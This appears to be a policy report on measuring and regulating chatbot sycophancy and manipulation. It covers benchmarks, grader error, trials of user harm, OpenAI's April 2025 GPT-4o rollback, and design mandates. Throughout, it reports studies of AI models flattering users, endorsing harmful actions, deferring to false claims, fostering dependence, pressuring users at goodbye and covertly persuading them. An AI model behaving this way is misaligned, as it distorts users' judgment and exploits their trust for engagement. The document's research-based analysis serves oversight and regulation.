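The team used a language model to grade whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and checked its grades against human ones. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For the advice requests, their rate was 48% above a human baseline of 39%. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit conflicts, where readers had ruled against every poster, and in 47% of the cases involving harmful actions.

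The figure "49% more often" appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The human baseline for the Reddit posts is zero, so no ratio can be calculated for them, and the figures for the three sets average about 49. The difference matters to anyone who wants to base a legal limit on these results, because the models affirmed about 87% of the advice requests if the figure is a gap and about 58% if it is a ratio.

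The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions counted, so a 47% rate would amount to about 10% of all replies. A company could truthfully report either number, but the lower one may understate sycophancy because the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

#### What the affirmation did to users

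The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had sided against them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other.

Participants who received affirmation felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A grader who counts affirmations is therefore measuring something that can affect people's judgment.

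Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the chatbot. A regulator therefore can't use customer satisfaction as the test. Grading the chatbot's tone wouldn't help either, because a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of criticism. A rule that moved chatbots from affirming users to staying neutral might have a smaller effect than the one measured. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) later compared a sycophantic chatbot with neutral and challenging ones.

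Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to audit models with metrics like theirs before release.

### A design code turned into a benchmark

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test a wider range of behavior. They first wrote a design code, with input from psychologists and from trust-and-safety staff at AI companies, based on the principles that a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong use beyond what the user needs. The detailed requirements resemble New York's list of banned outputs. For example, a chatbot should not flatter users, go along with their mistaken claims, say it has feelings or offer itself as a substitute for friends.

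The team then searched 1.4 million English-language conversations between real users and ChatGPT for opening messages that had led to violations. It kept 322 of these messages and added 647 rewritten ones, for a total of 969. The test checks each reply only against the requirements that its prompt is known to put at risk, for a total of 3,147 checks per model.

The team published the benchmark in May 2026 and later added models released that September. Across 26 models, the share of failed checks ranges from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, which came out 19 months later. That drop suggests companies can reduce this behavior considerably. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Averaged over all models, replies failed 54% of the flattery checks. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference.

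The benchmark includes these prompts because older models had failed on them, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Grok-4.7 almost certainly breaks the code in far fewer than 13.8% of its everyday replies. A law that allowed "5% sycophantic replies" without specifying the prompts would be close to meaningless, because testers could make almost any chatbot pass by mostly asking questions that rarely lead to sycophancy, such as ones about the weather.

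#### Longer conversations

A test of first replies can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of the checks on opening messages and 64.7% in the longer conversations, and its rank fell from sixth to fourteenth. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because one bad reply anywhere in a conversation counts as a failure.

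In another experiment, a language model played the user and continued conversations with three older chatbots. Within three more exchanges, a later reply broke a requirement in 45.9% of cases where the first reply had met it, and in 82.4% of cases where the first reply had broken it. Violations therefore cluster in certain conversations, and a test that samples isolated replies would not show this.

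#### What a reply cannot show

Some requirements in the code concern the product around the model. They cover excessive notifications, unpredictable rewards that bring users back, support for users' own time limits, and the introduction of unrequested voice calls or surprise messages. An inspector can open the app to check whether it supports time limits, which a grader can't tell from a single reply.

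#### How far graders agree

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the benchmark, and the team compared its grades with those of human annotators. On flattery, two people agreed with each other on 90% of the replies, but the model agreed with them on only 70%. Models from OpenAI and Google did slightly worse, at 65%. These figures are rough because each is based on only 20 replies, but judging whether praise was excessive seems harder for the models than for people.

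When the same three models graded all the replies, they ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between every pair of rankings. However, Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate was 28.5% when Claude Opus 4.6 graded it and 41.2% when GPT-5.4 did, so it would pass a 35% limit with the first grader and fail with the second. A law with a numerical limit would therefore have to specify the grader or adjust the limit for each one.

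The team also reworded 18 prompts slightly without changing their meaning, and the verdict flipped in 21.9% of comparisons. About half of the flips introduced a violation and half removed one, so they largely cancel out in an average over thousands of checks. They matter more in a case based on a single reply, because the same child might have gotten an acceptable answer with different phrasing.

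### Why a chatbot can pass one test and fail another

An older benchmark, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the definition matters. *DarkBench* used 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behavior, including sycophancy and "user retention", which means fostering a false sense of friendship. It tested 14 models, the newest from 2024, and used three language models as graders. The unwanted behavior appeared in 48% of the conversations overall. Sycophancy was the rarest kind, at 13%, whereas user retention appeared in 77% of the conversations meant to provoke it. Claude 3 Opus scored 1% on sycophancy and 84% on user retention, so how well it did under a rule would have depended on which of the two behaviors the rule covered.

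Kran and colleagues' figure for sycophancy is low partly because they defined it narrowly. They counted a reply only if it was at least slightly dishonest in a way that reinforced the user's views, while Cheng and colleagues counted any explicit affirmation of the user's action, honest or not. Kran and colleagues also took one reply per prompt with randomness switched off, which can miss behavior that appears only some of the time.

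Other tests measure whether a model gives way under pressure. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) combined several such tests. One follows a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and records whether the model abandons it. Another counts the turns in a debate before the model changes sides. A third scores advice on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts a mistaken framing of the problem.

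Two replies described earlier show how these definitions differ. ChatGPT praised a user for stopping medication, and GPT-4 changed its answer for the largest rice producer from China to India.

| What the test counts as sycophancy | Praise for stopping medication | Switching from China to India |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when challenged | No | Yes |
| Explicitly affirming the user's action | Yes | No |
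| Going along with a wrong or questionable claim | Yes | Yes |
| Dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader |

A company could make its model flatter users less often without making it defer less often to their mistakes, or the reverse. Huang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.58, between the two rates, even within a single benchmark.

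It is also unclear how well these definitions match what users experience as sycophancy. A review of the field, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), found that researchers rarely ask people whether the replies seem sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues have since developed a rating scale and validated it with the methods psychologists use for questionnaires (*The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026). The scale should make human ratings easier to compare, but legislators still have to decide which kinds of sycophancy to limit.

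### Warranted praise and needless disagreement

For factual questions, testers can use an answer key to decide whether the chatbot was right to agree. For essays, business plans and family quarrels, they need another standard, such as expert opinion or a vote among readers. Du and colleagues add that flattery can be factually accurate and still exaggerate someone's merits, so checking the facts in a reply is not enough.

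One practical way to measure sycophancy is to give a chatbot work of known quality. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzes posts by Reddit users, some of whom had already tried this. One proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. A regulator could run a similar test with matched pairs of good and weak essays, and a chatbot that praised both equally would be flattering.

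Emotional support is harder to grade this way. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often seek affirmation, and they argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence shows that some users value affirmation, not that it helps them. Participants in Cheng's experiments also preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize. Still, a grader who treated every comforting sentence as sycophantic would overcount sycophancy.

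Companies can also overcorrect. A chatbot that disagreed with everyone would do very well on most of these tests but be useless. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, had a simulated user suggest the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained to reason about the user's claim accepted 64.8 to 79.6%.

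*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off with several methods, which often reduced justified changes of mind along with unjustified agreement. The trade-off may depend partly on how the model is tested. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the two behaviors rise and fall together when a model has to answer before it can finish reasoning, but not when it has enough room to finish.

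A compliance test should report both how often the chatbot gives way to a user who is wrong and how often it accepts a correction from a user who is right. If a rule capped only the first rate, the easiest way to comply might be to make the chatbot resist all corrections, including valid ones.

### How grader errors distort a 5% limit

Suppose a rule allows up to 5% of a chatbot's replies to be sycophantic, and everyone agrees on the test prompts and the definition of sycophancy. The grader catches 90% of sycophantic replies but also wrongly flags 5% of non-sycophantic ones. A company submits a chatbot whose true rate is 2%.

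Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are sycophantic. The grader catches 18 of them but also flags 49 of the 980 good replies. The chatbot's score is therefore 67 out of 1,000, or 6.7%, and it fails, even though almost three-quarters of the flagged replies were not sycophantic.

In general, if $p$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of sycophantic replies the grader catches and $f$ is the share of good replies it wrongly flags, the measured rate $q$ is

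$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

Without the correction, the rule makes little sense, because false flags alone would give a chatbot that never flattered anyone a score of 5%, which is already the limit. To allow a true rate of 5%, the regulator would have to set the limit on the uncorrected score at 9.25%.

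The correction works only if the regulator knows the grader's error rates. If the grader flagged 8% of this chatbot's good replies while the regulator assumed 5%, the corrected rate would be about 5.5% and the chatbot would fail after all. This could easily happen, because a grader may be stricter about one company's writing style than another's. The regulator would need to have people grade a sample of each chatbot's replies, and to repeat this when the chatbot or the grader changed.

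Chance adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 replies, the 95% margin of error around the corrected 2% is about 1.8 percentage points. That sample is large enough to pass this chatbot, but one with a true rate of 4% would need a much larger sample. Measurement would be far less reliable if the grader misjudged 30% of both good and bad replies, because a chatbot that was never sycophantic would then appear sycophantic in 30% of its replies.

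### What "at any point" means at scale

If New York's "at any point" covers every reply, even very rare flattery breaks the law. A model that flattered users in one reply out of 10,000 would do far better than any model in these studies, but at a million replies a day it would still produce 100 violations a day.

A laboratory test would probably miss them. A test of 1,000 replies has less than a 10% chance of including even one. For a 95% chance, testers would need about 30,000 replies, and they would still have to recognize such a reply.

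Counting by conversation also gives a much higher rate than counting by reply. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% of replies would pass the 5% rule, but if its sycophantic replies were spread at random, about 64% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one. The real share would probably be lower because violations cluster, but the affected users would then encounter more of them.

The company could instead run the grader on all of its daily traffic. At the error rates above, the grader would catch 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 50,000 good replies. Human reviewers would have to read an average of more than 550 flagged replies to find one real violation.

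## Can harm to users be measured well enough to set a limit?

Researchers can measure an average effect on users if it is fairly large and appears within a few weeks. They have much more trouble measuring small effects, harm that takes months to develop, and harm to a small minority of users. A legal limit on dependence or loneliness is therefore practical for some harms and for large companies, but probably not for other harms or smaller companies.

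Such a limit might prohibit a chatbot from raising people's average score on a dependence questionnaire by more than a set amount over a month of use. To check compliance, researchers would run a randomized trial, in which they randomly assign people to the chatbot or to something else and compare the scores at the end. They usually report the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small, would move someone with a median score past about 8% of other people.

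### What the trials found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the version revised in October 2025, the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not test whether using it at all did harm.

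Ibrahim and colleagues isolated the effects of sycophancy in five studies released in May 2026. In the longest, they assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise actions they had taken or were considering. During those weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The sycophantic chatbot group spent no less time with other people.

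That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Only one of the four main outcomes clearly differed, and it concerned where people would seek personal advice. People with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family. A shorter study with 592 people suggests one reason. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

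Trials can also measure attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder ones did. But they had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. So a warm chatbot could exceed a limit on attachment even if it stayed within a limit on loneliness.

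Distorted judgment is harder to study, because people in a laboratory discuss whatever the researchers ask them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic arose naturally. This moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations.

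The covert effect was small partly because people rarely encountered the arguments. The team paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added prompts about economic topics, yet basic income never came up for 40% of the covert group. A regulator who tested only conversations about basic income would measure an effect about ten times as large as the one in ordinary use. The gap may be smaller for flattery, since a chatbot can flatter someone in almost any conversation.

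Even with a precise measurement of harm, legislators would have to decide where to set the limit. The EU's proposed KIDS Act targets features "likely to create emotional dependencies", but Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that a child may return to a chatbot, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Six points of sadness on a 100-point scale might be a warning sign or just how people feel when something pleasant ends.

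### Why time spent is an ambiguous proxy

Companies already record how long people use their products, so time spent is the easiest thing a rule could limit. But useful products and compulsive ones both increase it. An hour with a chatbot that teaches a student algebra counts the same as an hour with one that pleads with her not to leave. Time spent may also fall either because an assistant answers questions faster or because it has become worse and people stop using it.

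Habit alone also does not distinguish companion chatbots from other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, so a limit based on habit would have restricted the games first.

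Time spent can also stay the same when users dislike a change. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, perhaps because the team paid them to take part.

A better measure would compare how much people use a chatbot with how much they enjoy it or want to use it. Kirk and colleagues did something similar by tracking "liking" (how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot) and "wanting" (how sad they felt when conversations ended). Both rose in 45% of participants. In another 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a sign of dependence. Counting minutes could easily fail to distinguish these two groups. Regulators could also measure unwanted use by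 asking people how often they stay longer than they meant to, though people don't always remember or admit it.

### What OpenAI's measurements missed in April 2025

Users' approval is as ambiguous a measure of harm as the time they spend with an AI. The GPT-4o update that praised people for stopping their medication had done well on almost everything OpenAI measured before release.

Besides the reward for thumbs-up clicks, the update included changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it on its own, so the problem may have come from combining them. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user also made the effects of sycophancy worse.

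OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. In A/B tests, the company normally looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures record what people like or do at the time, so they would not show that someone made a worse decision a week later.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI chose to trust favorable numbers over a few people's impression that something was off, which it later called "the wrong call".

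The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company published two explanations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. The second, from May 2, announced changes to the release process:

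- Sycophancy tests before release.
- Power to block a release over behavior problems, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.
- An early trial phase for some models, with users who volunteer to give feedback.
- Public notice of even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The promise about long-term satisfaction may achieve the least, because a company could wait several weeks, measure satisfaction again and still prefer a sycophantic model. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

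OpenAI noticed its mistake quickly because the replies were embarrassing and users shared them. A small rise in loneliness would produce no such screenshots.

### Slow harm and small groups

Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these replies is obviously harmful, but over months they might lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of people. A short trial could end before that happened.

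Some effects appear only with repetition. A month after the experiment began, people who had talked to one of Kirk's warmer chatbots every weekday were more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to a colder one. Warmth made no significant difference among 1,506 others who had talked to a chatbot only once. Short trials can also overstate a chatbot's appeal. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation.

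Researchers can also mistake the effect of repeated use for the effect of a feature. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot daily for five days, with or without personalization. They found that several changes over the week, such as how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. Without the comparison group, they might have attributed these changes to personalization.

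No randomized trial described here gave people a chatbot for longer than about three months. Longer trials are difficult because companies keep changing their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. By the end of a one-year trial of the original version, few people would still be using that version, and OpenAI could reasonably say the result no longer applied.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 1% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. Average loneliness rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, which almost no trial could detect. A regulator would do better to count the people who cross a threshold for serious harm. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on well-being, but estimated that for every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person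 showed the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking. When the warmer version was combined with emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11. These estimates are rough because individual trajectories are noisy and people with colder versions showed the pattern too.

Rare events are hard to detect even when researchers count people. If one user in 1,000 had a mental health crisis in a year and a chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

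Researchers can look for vulnerable groups in advance, but they have to guess which traits matter. Ibrahim and colleagues checked several traits, including weak social ties, an agreeable personality and prior trust in AI, and found no sign that the effects of sycophancy were concentrated in people with those traits. This is some evidence that the risk is not limited to unusual users. Regulators can learn little from this about children or people having a psychotic episode, however, and no ethics board would let researchers assign such a person to a chatbot designed to agree with everything.

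### Which product caused it?

A regulator who finds that chatbot users are lonelier than other people still has to show that a particular company is responsible. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion, and an event such as a divorce could cause both the loneliness and the use. Observational studies can track people over time and adjust for known differences, but they can't fully rule out these explanations.

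Experiments that take AI away at random provide more convincing evidence. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension blocking a list of AI sites. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased contact with others. This is evidence about AI assistants in general. If the study had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants might have switched to Claude or Gemini. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have left out the most dependent users.

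The clearest way to hold one company responsible is to compare two versions of its product. Kirk's and Ibrahim's teams each used a single model and changed only its behavior, so random assignment lets them attribute the differences to warmth or sycophancy. A company could likewise give a less flattering version to a random group of users. A rule could then limit how much worse off users of the standard version may be than that group, although someone would have to choose the comparison version.

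The choice of comparison group can decide whether a study finds harm. After a month, Kirk's participants who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, but they were no worse off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The political group had improved. Emotional conversations therefore look harmful in the first comparison but only unhelpful in the second. The second comparison is less certain because the team did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation study or the month-long one.

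### How large a trial has to be

Suppose researchers compare the average scores of two equal groups. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and they test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For an effect of $d$ standard deviations, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

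people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 needs about 39,200. Because the formula squares $d$, an effect one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many people.

Ibrahim's trial had about 340 people in each group, enough to reliably detect an effect of roughly 0.21 standard deviations. If it had found no difference in social satisfaction, an effect of 0.1 would still have been quite possible.

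Researchers need fewer participants than the formula gives if they adjust for people's scores before the trial. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. With such an adjustment, Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth on emotional health at zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations on that outcome would therefore be testable with around 2,000 people, but a limit of 0.02 would not. Even with 2,566 people completing the final survey, Velez and colleagues could barely distinguish their covert effect of 0.034 from zero.

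Even an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations matters for a product with a huge audience. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If it had raised loneliness by that much for all of them, about a million more users would have scored above the cutoff that previously marked the loneliest 5%, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

A company that large could also run the trial. The table compares it with a hypothetical startup that has 50,000 users.

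| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | People in both groups | Share of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 | Share of the startup's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 780 | Under 0.001% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | Under 0.001% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 12,560 | 0.003% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 78,400 | 0.016% | More users than it has |

The startup could recruit paid volunteers instead. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $4 completion bonus, or roughly $47 per person for five daily sessions. At that rate, payments alone would come to about $150,000 to detect an effect of 0.1 and about $3.7 million to detect an effect of 0.02. A month of daily sessions would cost several times more. Paid volunteers may also differ from people who seek out the startup's product.

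The rule also has to establish whether an unclear result counts for or against the company. If a company breaks the rule only when a trial shows significant harm, it has a reason to run a small trial that is unlikely to detect any. If the company must instead show that the harm is below the limit, a small trial makes this harder. With a limit of 0.1 and a chatbot that causes no harm, the company would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of showing it. OpenAI could run a trial of that size for every major update, but a startup might have to choose between running the trial and improving its product.

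Legislators could exempt small firms, as California exempts them from its audits until 2032. But companion apps often come from small firms, and users may be more attached to these apps than most people are to ChatGPT. Several startups could instead share the cost of one trial of a feature they all use, such as a chatbot saying it missed the user, though the result would apply only to that feature.

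## Do required design features reduce manipulation?

Design mandates avoid the expense of trials, because an inspector only has to check whether a feature is present. The benefit to users is less certain. Experiments best support banning specific tactics, such as making people feel guilty for saying goodbye. The case is weaker for repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human, and some researchers think these reminders could harm isolated users.

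### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists disclosure among the core requirements of American chatbot bills, which differ on when and how the notice must appear. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require a notice before the chatbot's first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. The notice should correct any false belief that the chatbot is human. For users who already know it isn't, the notice might weaken the feeling of talking to a person.

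A notice at the start of a conversation that a chatbot is an AI could stop someone from confiding in it because they think it is human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people disclosed more personal information to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was human.

However, most people who open a companion app presumably know they are talking to a chatbot. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may do little for these users. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it "a mistake to assume that mandated reminders will significantly reduce risks" for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

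The two researchers also describe how reminders could do harm. An isolated person might become more distressed if told every few hours that their main source of comfort is not human. The researchers also argue that people may make more intimate disclosures when reminded that they are talking to a machine, according to the public radio station WUWM (2026). The law does not protect those disclosures as it protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer.

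The experiment that Dolan describes, in which people told the chatbot less when they knew what it was, seems to conflict with the argument about disclosure but doesn't refute it, because it varied what people believed from the start and did not test reminders on people who already knew. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo offer reasoning rather than a trial, and they accept that well-timed reminders may help in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best. Until that research is done, one clear notice at the start is easier to justify than an hourly one.

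Reminding users that a chatbot is software is also a poor remedy for flattery, because they can know this and still believe its praise. A human-like style made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### Break prompts and time limits

A break prompt interrupts a conversation but lets the user continue, while a time limit ends it. Break prompts are less intrusive, but they depend on self-control, which a dependent user may lack. They can also come too late or not at all. If a three-hour clock restarts with every session, a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour at a time, five times a day, never sees a prompt.

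The largest study of a time limit comes from video games. In November 2019, the Chinese government told online game companies to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, compared play in the 11 weeks before the rule with play in the 11 weeks after it. Their data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The data covered about 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles in mainland China.

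The team defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in a given week before the rule and 0.88% afterward. The rule probably did not cause the increase, because heavy play rose by more over the same weeks in countries such as Belgium, Poland and Sweden. The team also followed 10,000 profiles that were active every week and again found no reduction due to the rule. In September 2021, the government cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Heavy play then rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

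This is weaker evidence against time limits than it seems, because the data did not include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, a rule that completely ended heavy play among them would have lowered the overall rate only from 0.77% to 0.72%, and a modest rise among adults could have hidden the drop. The team had also decided in advance that only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice, and a rule that applied to 6% of players could hardly have produced one.

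Zendle and colleagues cannot rule out a reduction among minors, but they think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children could have borrowed an adult's account or hidden their location with a virtual private network. They could also have moved from large companies' games to those of small developers, who are harder to police and make most of the games in the Unity data. In that case, the study would have counted the children who moved but missed the drop in play in the games they left.

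Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* studied minors directly and reached a different result. It found that the 2021 rule reduced their daily internet use by 56 minutes but had no measurable effect on their study time, grades or health. If that is right, a strict limit can change how children spend their time without producing the benefits legislators hoped for.

A time limit on chatbots might work better or worse than one on games. ChatGPT users felt less lonely after a two-week break from AI assistants, but they had volunteered for the break. California's default limit of two hours a day applies to each company separately, so a child with accounts at three companies could spend six hours a day with chatbots. A limit also doesn't restrict what the chatbot says during the permitted time.

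### Limits on memory

Language models do not remember earlier conversations. IAPP's *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* explains that they are "stateless" and that each reply is a separate calculation. An app makes a model seem to remember by storing earlier conversations, or notes about them, and adding some of that text to the new prompt. A company can therefore turn memory off without retraining the model.

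*AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* (Dignum, Ericson and Tucker, 2025) proposes erasing past chats to prevent "emotional continuity". A chatbot with no record of past chats cannot ask about something personal a user said the day before, so it should feel less like a friend.

There is better evidence that memory limits would reduce sycophancy than that they would reduce attachment. User profiles increased sycophancy in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, and memory sometimes worsened it in GPT-4o. But Akbulut and colleagues traced changes in closeness mainly to repeated use, which a memory limit would not prevent.

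Users can also get around the limit by pasting in an earlier conversation. New York's rule depends partly on when a session ends, but the law does not define a session (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). A company might therefore treat a conversation before school and another after school as one session.

### Off switches

An off switch lets people who dislike a feature remove it, while everyone else keeps it. Article 17 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act applies this approach to autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the European Commission considered having companies turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU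 action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features off unless people chose them.

The default matters because people often like the features that affect them badly. Just over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, and many of them would probably leave sycophancy on. A label such as "tells you what you want to hear" might persuade some of them to turn it off, but a company would have little reason to write one.

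ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that addictive design is an invented category. It says the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could also cover books and television. The challenge to the word "addictive" is fair, but a feature need not cause a clinical disorder to keep people in a conversation they are trying to leave, and researchers can test for this effect directly.

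### Bans on named tactics

Pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is a tactic specific enough to ban. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps. In each of 200 trials per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people classified each reply.

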